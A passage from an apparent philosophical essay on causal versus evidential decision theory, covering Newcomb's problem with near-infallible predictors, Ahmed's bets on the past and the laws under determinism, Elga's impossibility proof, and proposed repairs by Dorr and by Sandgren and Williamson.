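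Howard Sobel, who had written about this kind of predictor in *Infallible predictors* (1988), accepts Fischer's advice about inerrant predictors in his 1998 book *Puzzles for the Will* but rejects the rest. He compares the agent to someone who is sure that one of two doors is sealed but doesn't know which. She can wonder which door she will leave by and hope that the better prize is behind it, but she has nothing to decide. Sobel adds that if whatever she does is the only thing she could do, either choice is rational by default under Fischer's own principle.

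Fischer replies that a person can make a choice without having alternatives. Even if she knows that only one choice is available, she can weigh her reasons for each door and judge which it would be rational to choose.

That reply may save her deliberation, but it doesn't give a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. Fischer reaches the one-box answer by comparing one-boxing after one prediction with two-boxing after the other. This is the evidential comparison, which he sets aside when the predictor is merely inerrant.

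His principle is also hard to limit to infallible predictors. If extending the past includes keeping the laws of nature, then in a deterministic world only one act can extend the past, however reliable the predictor is. Fischer's dominance argument would then fail for fallible predictors too, and an agent would need to know whether determinism is true before she could choose.

### Whether certainty makes a difference

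Arif Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) considers a predictor who, like the friend with the card, is certainly correct in fact. Ahmed argues that thinking this certainty makes a difference is irrational and reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion.

An example shows why switching at certainty is hard to defend. Suppose the predictor is infallible on working days but sometimes takes a day off, and on those days the host tosses a coin to decide whether to put the million in the box. You don't know whether today is a working day. Let e be the chance that it is a day off.

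1. On a working day, you would take one box, because you think that this is worth $999,000 more than taking both.
2. On a day off, you would take both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more.
3. Today, then, the advantage of taking one box is (1 − e) × 999,000 − e × 1,000, or 999,000 − 1,000,000e.

If the predictor takes one day off in every 20 billion, the possibility of a day off reduces this advantage by far less than a cent. Taking one box is still the better choice unless e is above 0.999. At that value, the predictor is right in only 50.05% of games, and below that accuracy, taking both boxes is better under EDT.

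So someone who takes one box from an infallible predictor for this reason should also take one box from a nearly infallible one. The example doesn't show that taking one box is right. A causal decision theorist thinks taking both boxes is $1,000 better on working days and on days off, so she should take both whatever e is.

Someone who wants to switch could reject the averaging and say that certainty gives the agent a different kind of reason. But it is hard to see what that reason could be if her beliefs about what her act influences stay the same. The difference between the card and the waiter's note does give her a different kind of reason, but it isn't a difference in accuracy, since she can be certain that her friend's card is right and only fairly confident that the waiter heard her properly.

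The works that *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* cites include several on the certainty effect, which is people's tendency to care more about the step from very likely to certain than about an equal step elsewhere. The economist Maurice Allais described choices of this kind in 1953. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested the effect in their 1981 paper *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which gave different groups of people these choices:

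| Choice | Smaller prize | Larger prize | Share who preferred the smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| Both chances cut to a quarter | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% |
| Two stages, with a 75% chance of going out at the first | $30 for certain at the second | 80% chance of $45 at the second | 74% |

If people weighted each prize by its probability, cutting both chances in the same proportion would not reverse their preference. In the third choice, players had to choose before the first stage, so their overall chances were the same as in the second choice, but most of them treated the $30 as if it were certain.

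The certainty effect could influence people's answers to Newcomb's problem, because taking one box from an infallible predictor looks like accepting a guaranteed million, and even a tiny chance of error removes the guarantee. But these experiments used lotteries, so they don't show that the effect explains why people switch in Newcomb's problem. The effect also isn't universal. In a 2008 study that Ahmed also cites, Sharoni Shafir and colleagues had people and honeybees learn the odds from experience. They found the certainty effect when the rewards were hard to tell apart and the opposite effect when it was easy.

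Neal suggests a more reasonable way for accuracy to matter. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, you might think you belong to a minority it can't predict, but this is harder to believe if it is right 99.99% of the time. Someone who follows EDT and starts out thinking that the predictor does no better than chance with people like her could therefore take both boxes at 90% and only one at 99.99%. Her choice would change because her act had become better evidence about the prediction, and she would not need to be certain of anything.

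### A perfect record as a sign of influence

Leslie (1991) imagines a player who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. A "Professor Laplace" has correctly predicted every choice. Leslie says this record can seem a strong reason to open only the opaque box, while the reasons for opening both seem as strong as ever.

The random choices make this record unusual because, like the experimenter's assignments in a controlled trial, they should leave only correlations that come from influence. If the player's random choices still match the earlier predictions, he has some reason to suspect that his choice affects what is in the box, by a trick or in some way he doesn't understand. (The professor may instead be able to foresee how the player will randomise.)

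Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal bearing on the contents, but only one if they couldn't rule out such an influence. With the usual sums, it takes very little doubt to make one box the better choice under CDT. Let q be the player's credence that his choice determines what is in the box. If it does, taking one box is better by $999,000, and if it doesn't, taking both is better by $1,000. The advantage of one box is therefore

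q × 999,000 − (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q − 1,000

This is positive if q is above one in a thousand. So a causal decision theorist can agree that an astonishing record should sometimes change the choice. The record does this by making the player doubt the part of the story that rules out influence.

### A predictor that someone could build

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal disagrees, because the predictor need not be nearly perfect for CDT and EDT to give different advice. It could sort people into groups, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and base its predictions on what earlier members of each group chose.

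Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In one, 90% of people take only the opaque box, and in the other, 90% take both. The predictor predicts that each person will do what most of their group does, so it is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. You don't know which way your group leans. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of 900,000 and taking both has an expected value of 101,000, because your choice is evidence about your group.

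Neal argues that in realistic cases like this you should take both boxes, and hopes this will be clear to everyone. The example makes the causal argument vivid. The million is in the box if most people in your group take one box, and you can't change what they did by leaving $1,000 behind. But the example is structured much like the smoking lesion, with the group in place of the gene, so it may not persuade someone who already accepts EDT's advice about the lesion.

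A predictor of this kind can also be very accurate without producing Newcomb's problem. Neal discusses a story that Viger and colleagues use to make fun of two-boxers, in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. Her friends in the audience have just scoffed at a contestant who took one box. Neal points out that the student can work out that her box is empty before she chooses, so she should take both boxes under EDT as well, just as she should if the box were transparent. CDT and EDT disagree only if the predictor's accuracy holds given everything the agent knows about herself.

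### An agent who may be the simulation

People in the same group still differ from one another, and someone who thinks carefully about the boxes may change her mind. Neal argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may never be possible. (Neal doesn't consider a perfect predictor, because it is hard to see how one could exist or how a participant could be certain that it was perfect.)

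On a functionalist view of the mind, whether something is conscious depends on how it works, not what it is made of. An accurate simulation of the participant would then be conscious too, and its experience would be just like hers. An agent looking at the boxes therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and her choice determines what goes into it.

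Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5 and cares only about how much the real participant wins. She also thinks it equally likely that the other version of her takes one box or both. Her scores under CDT are then

| | If she is the simulation | If she is the real participant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,500 | 500,000 | 750,250 |
| Both boxes | 500 | 501,000 | 250,750 |

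If she is the simulation and takes one box, the predictor puts the million in the opaque box. The real participant then gets the million, with an even chance of an extra $1,000. If she is the simulation and takes both boxes, the real participant gets either nothing or $1,000. If she is the real participant, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, by the usual argument.

Taking one box has an expected value 499,500 higher than taking both, whatever she expects the other version to do. More generally, if her credence that she is the simulation is s, the difference is s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000, so taking one box is better when s is above 1 in 1,001. She still gives weight to cases in which the simulation and the real participant choose differently and the prediction fails, but those cases no longer decide her choice, because her act may cause the prediction.

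The calculation requires her to care about the real participant's winnings even if she is only the simulation. If she cared only about money she could spend herself, and the simulation could never spend any, she would consider only the case in which she is real and take both boxes.

Neal also considers a predictor who runs several simulations because each is somewhat unreliable. The participant may then do best by choosing at random. For example, suppose the predictor runs 101 simulations and goes with the majority, and every version of the participant, including the real one, independently takes both boxes with probability 0.2. Most of the simulations will almost certainly take one box, in which case the million will be there. The real participant also collects the other $1,000 a fifth of the time, which adds $200 on average.

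A two-boxer can accept all this and still think that the agent in Newcomb's original problem should take both boxes, because she knows that she can't influence the prediction. The agent here thinks it quite likely that she can. Neal acknowledges that some people will say the simulation breaks the rules of the problem. The argument from simulation also differs from setting the output of a decision procedure, which favours one box even if the agent is sure she is the real participant.

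Neal's conclusion about nearly perfect predictors depends on there being no way to predict a person so well without creating a second conscious agent. People can sometimes prove what a computer program will do without running it. If a predictor could find a similar shortcut for human beings, the participant could be sure that she was the real person, and under CDT she should take both boxes however accurate the predictor was.

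## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the world at any one time determines what happens at every other time, including which act the agent does. The state of the world in 1900 is then a kind of prediction of her choice, and it can't be wrong as long as the laws hold. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor for this reason.

Bets on the past and the laws are harder for CDT than Newcomb's problem. An agent facing the oracle can hold the prediction fixed and suppose a different act, because she can give up the assumption that the oracle is accurate. But she can't influence the past or the laws, so she seems to have to hold both fixed, and together they entail what she does. Schwarz's 2014 blog post *Decision-making under determinism* traces the conflict to the fact that several things outside an agent's control can jointly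 entail something within her control. To suppose an act that she isn't going to do, she has to give up some of the past or some of the laws.

### Whether CDT breaks the laws of physics

Most causal decision theorists hold the past fixed and let the laws vary. *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics*, another blog post, argues that this is incoherent. In its example, Chell is a deterministic robot who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem. She compares taking one box with taking both, but her present state and the laws allow only one of these. To imagine the other, she holds everything before the act fixed. The post argues that she must also hold the laws fixed, because her choice doesn't change them, and that she therefore imagines a contradictory world, like one in which gravity always attracts and sometimes repels.

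The last step is a mistake, at least about Lewis's version of CDT. Chell can, without contradiction, imagine a world with a small miracle, where one of our laws doesn't hold, and deny that her act would have caused the law to fail. Still, the complaint points to a real drawback, since Chell has to let the laws vary with her act while insisting that she has no influence over them.

The problem also arises outside decision theory. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara repeats an example about Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law that is in fact true. Nobody would say that Frank's whole career would have been a mistake if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern. But this follows if any change to what happened would have required a small miracle, because Frank's law would then have been false.

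This does no harm in most decisions, because nothing the agent wants depends on whether the laws hold. Arif Ahmed designed two bets whose payoffs depend on the past and the laws.

### The bet on the past

In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a bet about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC. In Kment's version, which has the same payoffs but a more recent date, you are deciding whether to raise your arm, and either choice places a bet on P. P is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, necessitates that you don't raise it. You are certain that determinism is true and that you can't influence the past or the laws.

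| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You know that P is true if you keep your arm down and false if you raise it. So you will win $1 by keeping it down and lose $1 by raising it, and these amounts are the two acts' scores under EDT. You are certain that you won't end up in either of the $10 cells.

Under CDT you use the same credence in P for both acts, because P depends only on the past and the actual laws. If that credence is c, the scores are

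- raising your arm: 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1
- keeping it down: c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Raising your arm scores 9 more than keeping it down, whatever c is. If you are 90% sure that you will keep your arm down, c is 0.9, so raising it scores 8.9 and keeping it down scores −0.1. If you follow CDT's advice and become certain that you will raise your arm, c drops to zero and the scores fall to −1 and −10. You then expect to lose a dollar, and you believe you would have lost ten by keeping your arm down.

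Kment compares raising your arm to betting that you aren't taking that very bet. Ahmed points out that a bookmaker could win a dollar from everyone who raised their arm, every time they played, and that they could all know this in advance.

Ahmed argues that CDT doesn't allow you to delete the two $10 cells, even though you know that neither can come about. A defender of CDT might want to delete them because raising your arm would then pay −$1 and keeping it down $1, so CDT would give the right advice. But before you decide, you have some credence in P. On the causal view, if P is true, it would still be true if you raised your arm, so CDT has to weight the $10 by that credence.

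Ahmed also redescribes the bet by considering only the worlds that CDT compares. If P is true, you are in fact going to keep your arm down, so the closest world where you raise it contains a small miracle, and in that world you win $10. If P is false, you are going to raise your arm anyway, so raising it takes no miracle, and you lose $1. Raising your arm therefore wins only in a world where the laws are broken, which makes it a bet at ten to one that the laws are about to fail, even though you are certain that they aren't.

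A causal decision theorist can object that you cannot treat "the laws hold" as a fixed state when you compare the acts, because if P is true, the laws hold if you keep your arm down and fail if you raise it. She can say the same about "the prediction is correct" in Newcomb's problem, since that also depends on the agent's act. The objection is more awkward for the laws of nature, because it is very odd to think that whether they hold depends on what you do with your arm, while it is natural to think that you can make a prediction false.

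Ahmed accepts that the bet resembles Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, but thinks it is a stronger objection for two reasons. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even from an infallible predictor, but everyone Ahmed asked about the bet, in seminars and pubs, preferred to keep the hand down. Second, an infallible predictor is a fantasy, while plenty of sensible people believe both that determinism is true and that they choose freely. The second reason seems better, because the first rests on an informal poll.

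Denying determinism wouldn't remove every case of this kind. Suppose the laws make some fact Q about the distant past 80% likely given that Suzie lowers her hand and 20% likely given that she raises it. If she raises her hand, she wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Under EDT, raising has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and lowering has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Under CDT, the expected value of raising is 2 higher than that of lowering, whatever her credence in Q. Ahmed concludes that CDT still recommends betting against the laws. But all four outcomes are possible in this version, which is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 80% of the time. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can raise her hand in Suzie's case for the same reason.

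### How the bet is worded and settled

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, argues that the bet on the past seems so damaging partly because of how Ahmed presents it. Billy first tells Suzie that P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second bet, which she does by lowering her hand. P therefore implies that she will lower her hand, so she can make P false by raising it. If P is within her control, CDT also recommends lowering her hand.

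Ahmed's more careful wording, like Kment's, refers to the laws of the actual world. Schwarz thinks the word "actual" causes a different problem, and illustrates it with a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. You can bet for this proposition, winning $1 if it is true and losing $10 if it is false, or against it, winning $10 if it is false and losing $1 if it is true. The proposition can't be false, so you should obviously bet for it. But if you bet against it instead, your bet would differ from how it actually is, so it seems that the proposition would be false and you would win $10. CDT therefore appears to advise betting against a logical truth.

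Schwarz thinks the sentence expresses two propositions, a trivial one that is true in every world and another that is true only in a world exactly like this one. When someone offers you the bet, you naturally think of the trivial proposition, but when you ask what would have happened, you switch to the other. Schwarz thinks people read P in a similar way. On the natural reading, P means little more than that something will determine you to keep your arm down, and you can make that false by raising it. To specify a proposition that is clearly outside your control, Ahmed would need to list the possible physical states of the distant past that would make P true.

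Nobody can settle the bet by inspecting the state of every particle yesterday and working out what it implied about your arm. Ahmed suggests that the person offering the bet could watch what you do, and infer that P is false if you raise your arm. But then the payment depends on your act and not on the past, so under CDT you should keep your arm down and collect the dollar.

These problems disappear if nobody offers a bet, and you simply have a strong wish that the distant past was of the kind that leads to your lowering your hand, and a weaker wish to raise it. Schwarz agrees that CDT might recommend raising your hand in this case, and is inclined to think that is correct, but has no strong intuition about it. The distant past here plays the same role as the oracle's prediction. You would be pleased to learn that it was of the kind you want, but you can't affect it, whereas you can satisfy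 the weaker wish.

I think this considerably weakens the bet on the past. People find the answer obvious in a version where it's easy to suppose that the payment follows the act. Changing the case to avoid this makes it look much like Newcomb's problem, where people already disagree.

### The bet on the laws

Schwarz does share Ahmed's intuition about the other bet. Suppose you have strong evidence for D, a theory that states certain deterministic laws. You must either affirm D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down. You want only to say something true, so a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0. You are sure that your answer doesn't affect whether D is true. Clearly, you should affirm D.

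Under the usual version of CDT, however, denying D always scores at least as well as affirming it. If D is true and you are going to affirm it, the past and D together entail that you will. The closest world where you deny D has the same past, so D must be false there, and your denial would be true. So whenever you would speak truly by affirming D, you would also speak truly by denying it.

The table gives an example in which your credence in D is 0.9.

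| Possibility | Credence | If you affirmed D | If you denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and you will affirm it | 0.6 | True | True |
| D is true and you will deny it | 0.3 | False | False |
| D is false, whatever you do | 0.1 | False | True |

Affirming D scores 0.6 and denying it scores 0.7. The second row follows by the same reasoning as the first. If D is true and you are going to deny it, D is false in the closest world where you affirm it.

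Denying D scores 0.1 higher than affirming it because your credence that D would be false whatever you did is 0.1. McNamara notes that CDT requires you to deny D if you give that possibility any credence, and otherwise permits either answer. The margin is the same whichever answer you expect to give. If you are certain that you will affirm D, affirming scores 0.9 and denying scores 1. If you are certain that you will deny it, affirming scores 0 and denying scores 0.1.

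*Decision-making under determinism* describes a hypothetical scientist who follows this advice at a meeting. A colleague asks whether she doesn't accept the theory, given all their evidence. She would have to answer that she does believe it, but that it would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she had no way to say something true. She could add that her colleague should be grateful, because if she had affirmed it, the colleague's own answer would have been false too.

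Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), which introduced this bet, argues that CDT here violates the principles that motivated it. That seems fair, because the case for taking both boxes was that you shouldn't let something vary with your act if your act doesn't influence it, and here the truth of D varies with your act in the calculation. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, also starts from the principle that someone highly confident of a deterministic theory should be permitted to endorse it, other things being equal.

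An obvious thought is to keep the laws and let the past vary instead. Affirming D would then score 0.9 and denying it 0.1, as it should. But Kment shows that a revised bet brings the difficulty back. Let S be the exact state that the universe was actually in at noon yesterday. The payoffs are those of the bet on the past, but P now says that the laws, whatever they are, combine with S to necessitate that you keep your arm down. If you hold the laws fixed, P has the same truth value whichever act you suppose. The scores are again 11c − 1 for raising your arm and 11c − 10 for keeping it down. (Schwarz's worry about the word "actual" seems to apply here too, because you know S only as the state that the universe was actually in.)

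### Elga's proof

These arguments concern particular versions of CDT. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga proves more generally that no version can handle both bets if it scores an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent does it. The proof's only assumptions about supposition are that your credences under it obey the laws of probability and make you certain of the supposed act. EDT meets these conditions, as do all the versions of CDT that use counterfactuals, imaging or a fixed set of dependency hypotheses.

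The proof uses two decisions, and you start with the same credences in both. D is the proposition that certain laws hold without exception, and your credence in D is above one half. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand.

- **The laws.** Raising your hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. A true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0.
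- **The past.** You get M if H is true, and a further T if you keep your hand down. M and T can be any positive numbers.

The decision about the past has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million and T in place of the thousand. You can't influence H, and keeping your hand down is better by T whether or not H is true. A causal decision theorist would therefore like to say that you should raise your hand in the first decision and keep it down in the second.

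The next table gives your credences in the four combinations of H and D on each supposition. The letters stand for unknown probabilities.

| You suppose that you | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The two zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and you raise your hand, then the state of the world in 1900 together with D entails that you raise it, so H is true. You therefore can't raise your hand with D true and H false. And if H and D are both true, they entail that you raise your hand, so you can't keep it down. The rest is algebra:

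1. In the decision about the laws, raising your hand scores a, because you speak truly only if D is true. Keeping it down scores d + f. If raising is to score higher, d + f < a.
2. In the decision about the past, raising your hand scores M(a + b). Keeping it down scores Md + T, because you get T for certain and M if H is true. If keeping it down is to score higher, M(a + b) < Md + T, which means that a + b − d < T/M.
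3. This has to hold for all positive values of M and T, and T/M can be as small as you like. So a + b − d can't be above zero, which means that a ≤ d − b.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give d + f < d − b, and therefore b + f < 0.

But b and f are probabilities, so their sum can't be negative. Therefore, no way of supposing that an act is performed gives the desired answer in both decisions.

We can compare the two answers numerically using the example with credence 0.9 in D. Your credence in both H and D is 0.6, the same as your credence that D is true and you will affirm it, and your credence in D without H is 0.3. We divide the remaining 0.1 equally between H and its negation, and set M to 1,000,000 and T to 1,000.

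| What you keep when you suppose an act | Affirm D | Deny D | Past: raise your hand | Past: keep it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past | 0.6 | 0.7 | 650,000 | 651,000 |
| The laws | 0.9 | 0.1 | 950,000 | 51,000 |

If you hold the past fixed when you reason counterfactually, you get the causal answer about the past but the absurd answer about the laws. Holding the laws fixed instead leads you to affirm D, as you should, but you then give up what amounts to the extra thousand in Newcomb's problem.

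So a causal decision theorist has to reject the obvious answer about the laws, the two-boxing answer about the past, or the assumption that a single way of supposing acts settles both decisions. Each of these responses has defenders, and Elga doesn't choose between them.

### Why the two zeros matter

The proof depends on the two cells with zeros. Without those zeros, you could keep the same opinions about H and D whichever act you supposed. Each row would then be 0.6, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.05. Affirming D would score 0.9 and denying it 0.1. In the decision about the past, keeping your hand down would score 651,000 and raising it 650,000. These are the answers a causal decision theorist wants.

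In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, CDT can give a weight of 0.3 to a case with zero credence because the case is logically possible. Doing the same here would give a weight of 0.6 to keeping your hand down when H and D are both true. No possible world fits that description, so no supposition that obeys the laws of probability can give it any weight.

The zero in the first row limits the score for affirming D to a. The zero in the second row means you can get M with your hand down only if D is false. If either cell could have positive weight, that weight would appear in step 1 or step 2, and the final sum would no longer have to be negative.

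Fusco describes the same two cells differently. On Fusco's description, the agent has zero credence in each cell because she trusts the laws completely as a predictor, and Elga assumes that this credence stays at zero under every kind of supposition. A causal decision theorist could then fairly ask why it should, since zero credences don't always stay at zero in Newcomb's problem. Fusco later begins to answer this by suggesting that the case entails zero objective chance for each cell, and that the agent's credences should follow the chances.

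Elga's own argument is shorter and seems stronger. D rules out exceptions and H is about what D entails, so no possible world fits either cell. This argument doesn't rely on the agent's confidence or on chance. Someone who rejects a principle about how credences or chances carry over into suppositions must therefore still accept this step, unless she gives up the laws of probability or allows impossible worlds.

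The same restriction affects EDT. In another example from *Decision-making under determinism*, you have strong evidence for two propositions like H and D and must say whether both are true. If the propositions were H and D, you would raise your hand to say yes and keep it down to say no. If you suppose you keep it down, H and D can't both be true, so "no" is certain to be correct. If you suppose you raise it, "yes" is at best very likely to be correct. So although your evidence supports "yes", every theory that Elga's proof covers, including EDT, favours "no" unless "yes" is also certain to be correct. An evidential decision theorist may not mind this much, because she would at least be sure of giving a true answer.

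### Holding both the past and the laws fixed

Elga's second result needs no bets or payoffs. Causal decision theorists often say that an agent should hold fixed her opinions about whatever she can't influence. Her credence in H, and her credence in D, should then stay the same whichever act she supposes. Using the letters in the table of supposed probabilities, this means that

- her credence in H is a + b when she supposes that she raises her hand and d when she supposes that she keeps it down, so d = a + b
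- her credence in D is a on the first supposition and e on the second, so e = a

The second row adds up to 1, so d + e + f = 1. Replacing d and e gives (a + b) + a + f = 1, so 2a = 1 − b − f. Since b and f can't be negative, a is at most one half. Because a is her credence in D, she can hold both opinions fixed only if she thinks D is no more likely than not.

If she raises her hand, D can be true only where H is true, and if she keeps it down, D can be true only where H is false. So if she holds her credences in D and H fixed across the two cases, her credence in D can't be higher than her credence in H or her credence that H is false. Those two credences add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than one half, and neither is her credence in D.

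In the earlier example her credence in D is 0.9 and her credence in H is 0.65. If she supposes that her hand stays down, D can be true only if H is false. So if she keeps her credence in H, her credence in D has to fall to 0.35 or less, although she is certain that keeping her hand down has no effect on the laws. The rule of holding fixed whatever she can't influence doesn't determine whether she should accept that fall or change her opinion about 1900 instead.

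## Proposed repairs for acts that past and laws rule out

On Lewis's account, an agent who can't keep both her opinion about 1900 and her opinion about the laws gives up the one about the laws, so she ends up denying a theory she believes. The proposed repairs give up something other than the laws.

### Keeping the laws and letting the past vary

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, holds that if you had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and all of earlier history would have been very slightly different. Lewis doubted that the differences could stay slight, because in a world like ours small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories, later states depend continuously on earlier ones. So if the past is finite, some initial state close to the actual one will keep history as similar as you like for as long as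 you like. The two histories might differ only in some remote decimal place of the particles' positions.

This does not change the usual advice about Newcomb's problem. If the agent had chosen differently, yesterday's world would have differed too little for an ordinary oracle to notice, so the prediction would have been the same and she should take both boxes. The proposal also gives the results Ahmed wants for the two bets. If you raised your arm, P would be false, so raising it is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. Your answer about D would make no difference to whether D is true, so you should affirm it.

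The drawback is that the distant past would have been different if you had merely raised your arm. Dorr thinks this is easier to accept than different laws, and compares two people to show why. Frank has devoted his career to a simple law. If the laws would have been different, his career would have been a mistake if someone had given him a glass of water. Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that no glass stands on her lectern during a certain debate. Her career would also have been a mistake if someone had put a glass there, but that is hardly surprising given what she claims. People can spend their lives on a simple law, but nobody can even state, in the language of physics, a fact about the early universe precise enough to settle where a glass will be.

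Dorr adds a case about decisions in which Nancy, who has spent her career arguing against Frank's law, now believes that he was right and wishes she hadn't wasted her career. If she holds the past fixed, she thinks that doing anything other than what she is going to do would make the law false and her career a success. So she always has most reason to do whatever she least expects to do, and she can never settle on anything.

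Letting the past vary also has counterexamples. One is Kment's revised bet, which is about what the laws imply when combined with yesterday's actual state. Anyone who holds the laws fixed will score raising her arm 9 higher than keeping it down. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* gives a simpler counterexample. Let G be the claim that the universe was once in a certain exact state. You are sure of determinism, have excellent evidence for G, and want only to say something true about it. Suppose your credence is 0.6 that G is true and you will affirm it, 0.3 that G is true and you will deny it, and 0.1 that G is false whatever you do. On Dorr's view, if G is true, it would have been false had you done otherwise. So affirming G scores 0.6 and denying it scores 0.7, the same figures that Lewis's view gives for D.

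Causal decision theorists developed their theory to handle Newcomb's problem, which is itself far-fetched, so it is hard for them to dismiss a case on the grounds that nobody could ever bet on such an exact state.

Schwarz has a different complaint. Take the version of the bet on the past in which nobody offers a bet and you simply want the past to be of the kind that leads to your lowering your hand. On Dorr's view, if you lowered it, the past would be as you want it. But it wouldn't be that way because you lowered your hand, and nothing good would result from your doing so. It is hard to see why that should count in favour of the act. (Schwarz would still take Dorr's version of CDT over EDT.)

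### Keeping both the past and the laws

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes to hold both the past and the laws fixed. It sounds wrong to say that if you had dropped a cup this morning, Newtonian physics would have been false or the early universe would have been different. The philosopher Daniel Nolan concludes that the closest world where you drop the cup may be an impossible one that combines the actual past and laws with the dropped cup.

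Some impossible worlds must count as distant from ours. In some of them every proposition is true, and if those were close, every counterfactual about something that didn't happen would be true. Nolan therefore treats a world as more distant the more impossibilities it contains. A world where Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly close to ours, while one where everything is true is very distant. Without this restriction, the closest world where you don't affirm D in the bet on the laws might be one where you also affirm it, and you would still get credit there for affirming a truth.

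With the restriction, affirming D would be speaking truly if and only if D is true, so affirming it scores 0.9 and denying it scores 0.1. You should still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Elga's proof no longer applies, because the two cells it sets to zero can now have nonzero weight.

Causal graphs give the same answer. In a graph with one node for D, one for the past, and arrows from both into your act, setting the act leaves both nodes at their prior probabilities, so D keeps its probability of 0.9. The calculation includes no test of whether the resulting combination of past, laws and act is consistent. *Decision-making under determinism* sketches a repair along these lines, in which the laws specify what would follow if one event were replaced by another.

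The same post also acknowledges a problem with this approach. Suppose D and the past together entail that you affirm D. On this approach, if you denied D, D would still be true and the past would be the same. What would be the case is therefore contradictory, and it isn't obvious how to put a value on a contradiction. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* values an impossible world by the outcome that holds there, which works if the contradiction doesn't involve anything the agent cares about. But she must also stop inferring that whatever follows from things that would be true would itself be true. Dorr considers giving up this inference and thinks it worse than accepting that the past would have been different.

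For readers who dislike impossible worlds, the paper offers a second method, which interprets the bet as being about whether this world, the actual one, obeys D. If D is true and you had acted otherwise, you would have been in a world that breaks D, but it would still be true that this world obeys it. Affirming D therefore wins exactly when D is true. Someone could insist that the bet is about the laws of whichever world you would end up in. The paper replies that this is not a genuine decision, because which act would win would depend on how you act. That reply seems a little convenient, though scientists who argue about the laws are arguing about the laws of this world.

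Both methods give worse results in other cases. If you also hold P fixed, CDT again recommends raising your arm in the bet on the past. Suppose a physicist tells you that if D is true, it determines that you will not affirm it. Your credence in D stays at 0.9, so CDT still recommends affirming D, although you now know that you can't do so truthfully. In another case from the paper, a bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. If you think there is a 10% chance that you will take it, its score is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89, and CDT recommends taking it.

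### Leaving out what the laws forbid

In their companion paper *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) imagine Simone, who is certain of determinism and 99% sure of some claim about the past. If she bets on the claim and it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000. If it is false, she loses $10. She also knows that if the claim is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. Under CDT, betting scores 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90, even though the only possible result of betting is losing $10.

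Sandgren and Williamson think that "if I bet, I would win a car" may well be true, but that it is no reason to bet. They call their theory Selective Causal Decision Theory. To score an act,

1. cross out each dependency hypothesis under which you know that the act would break a law;
2. rescale your credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1;
3. use those credences to score the act in the usual CDT way.

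Simone crosses out the hypothesis under which she would win, so betting scores −10 and declining scores 0. In the bet on the past, you cross out P when you score raising your arm, which gives −1, and you cross out not-P when you score keeping it down, which gives 1. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has no reason to think that either act would break a law under either hypothesis, so she crosses nothing out and takes both boxes.

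She crosses nothing out in the bet on the laws either, because she doesn't know which answer D determines. So with Lewis's counterfactuals, the selective theory alone still implies that she should deny D. Its inventors combine it with one of their two ways of making the laws robust, and the combined theory gives the answers that most causal decision theorists want in all three problems.

Ahmed argues that a theory that deserves to be called causal must give these cases some weight, because it evaluates acts by counterfactuals, which concern worlds that are certainly not actual. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a causal decision theorist needs counterfactuals to calculate an act's score, but may first use other reasoning to decide which cases to include. They also consider the worry that excluding a case amounts to using the act as evidence against a hypothesis. They answer that they exclude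 a case because it is futile to try to bring it about, not because the act would be bad news. This answer has some substance, since the agent's opinions about what the laws allow don't depend on what she is about to do. But in the bet on the past, they exclude exactly the cases to which EDT gives no weight.

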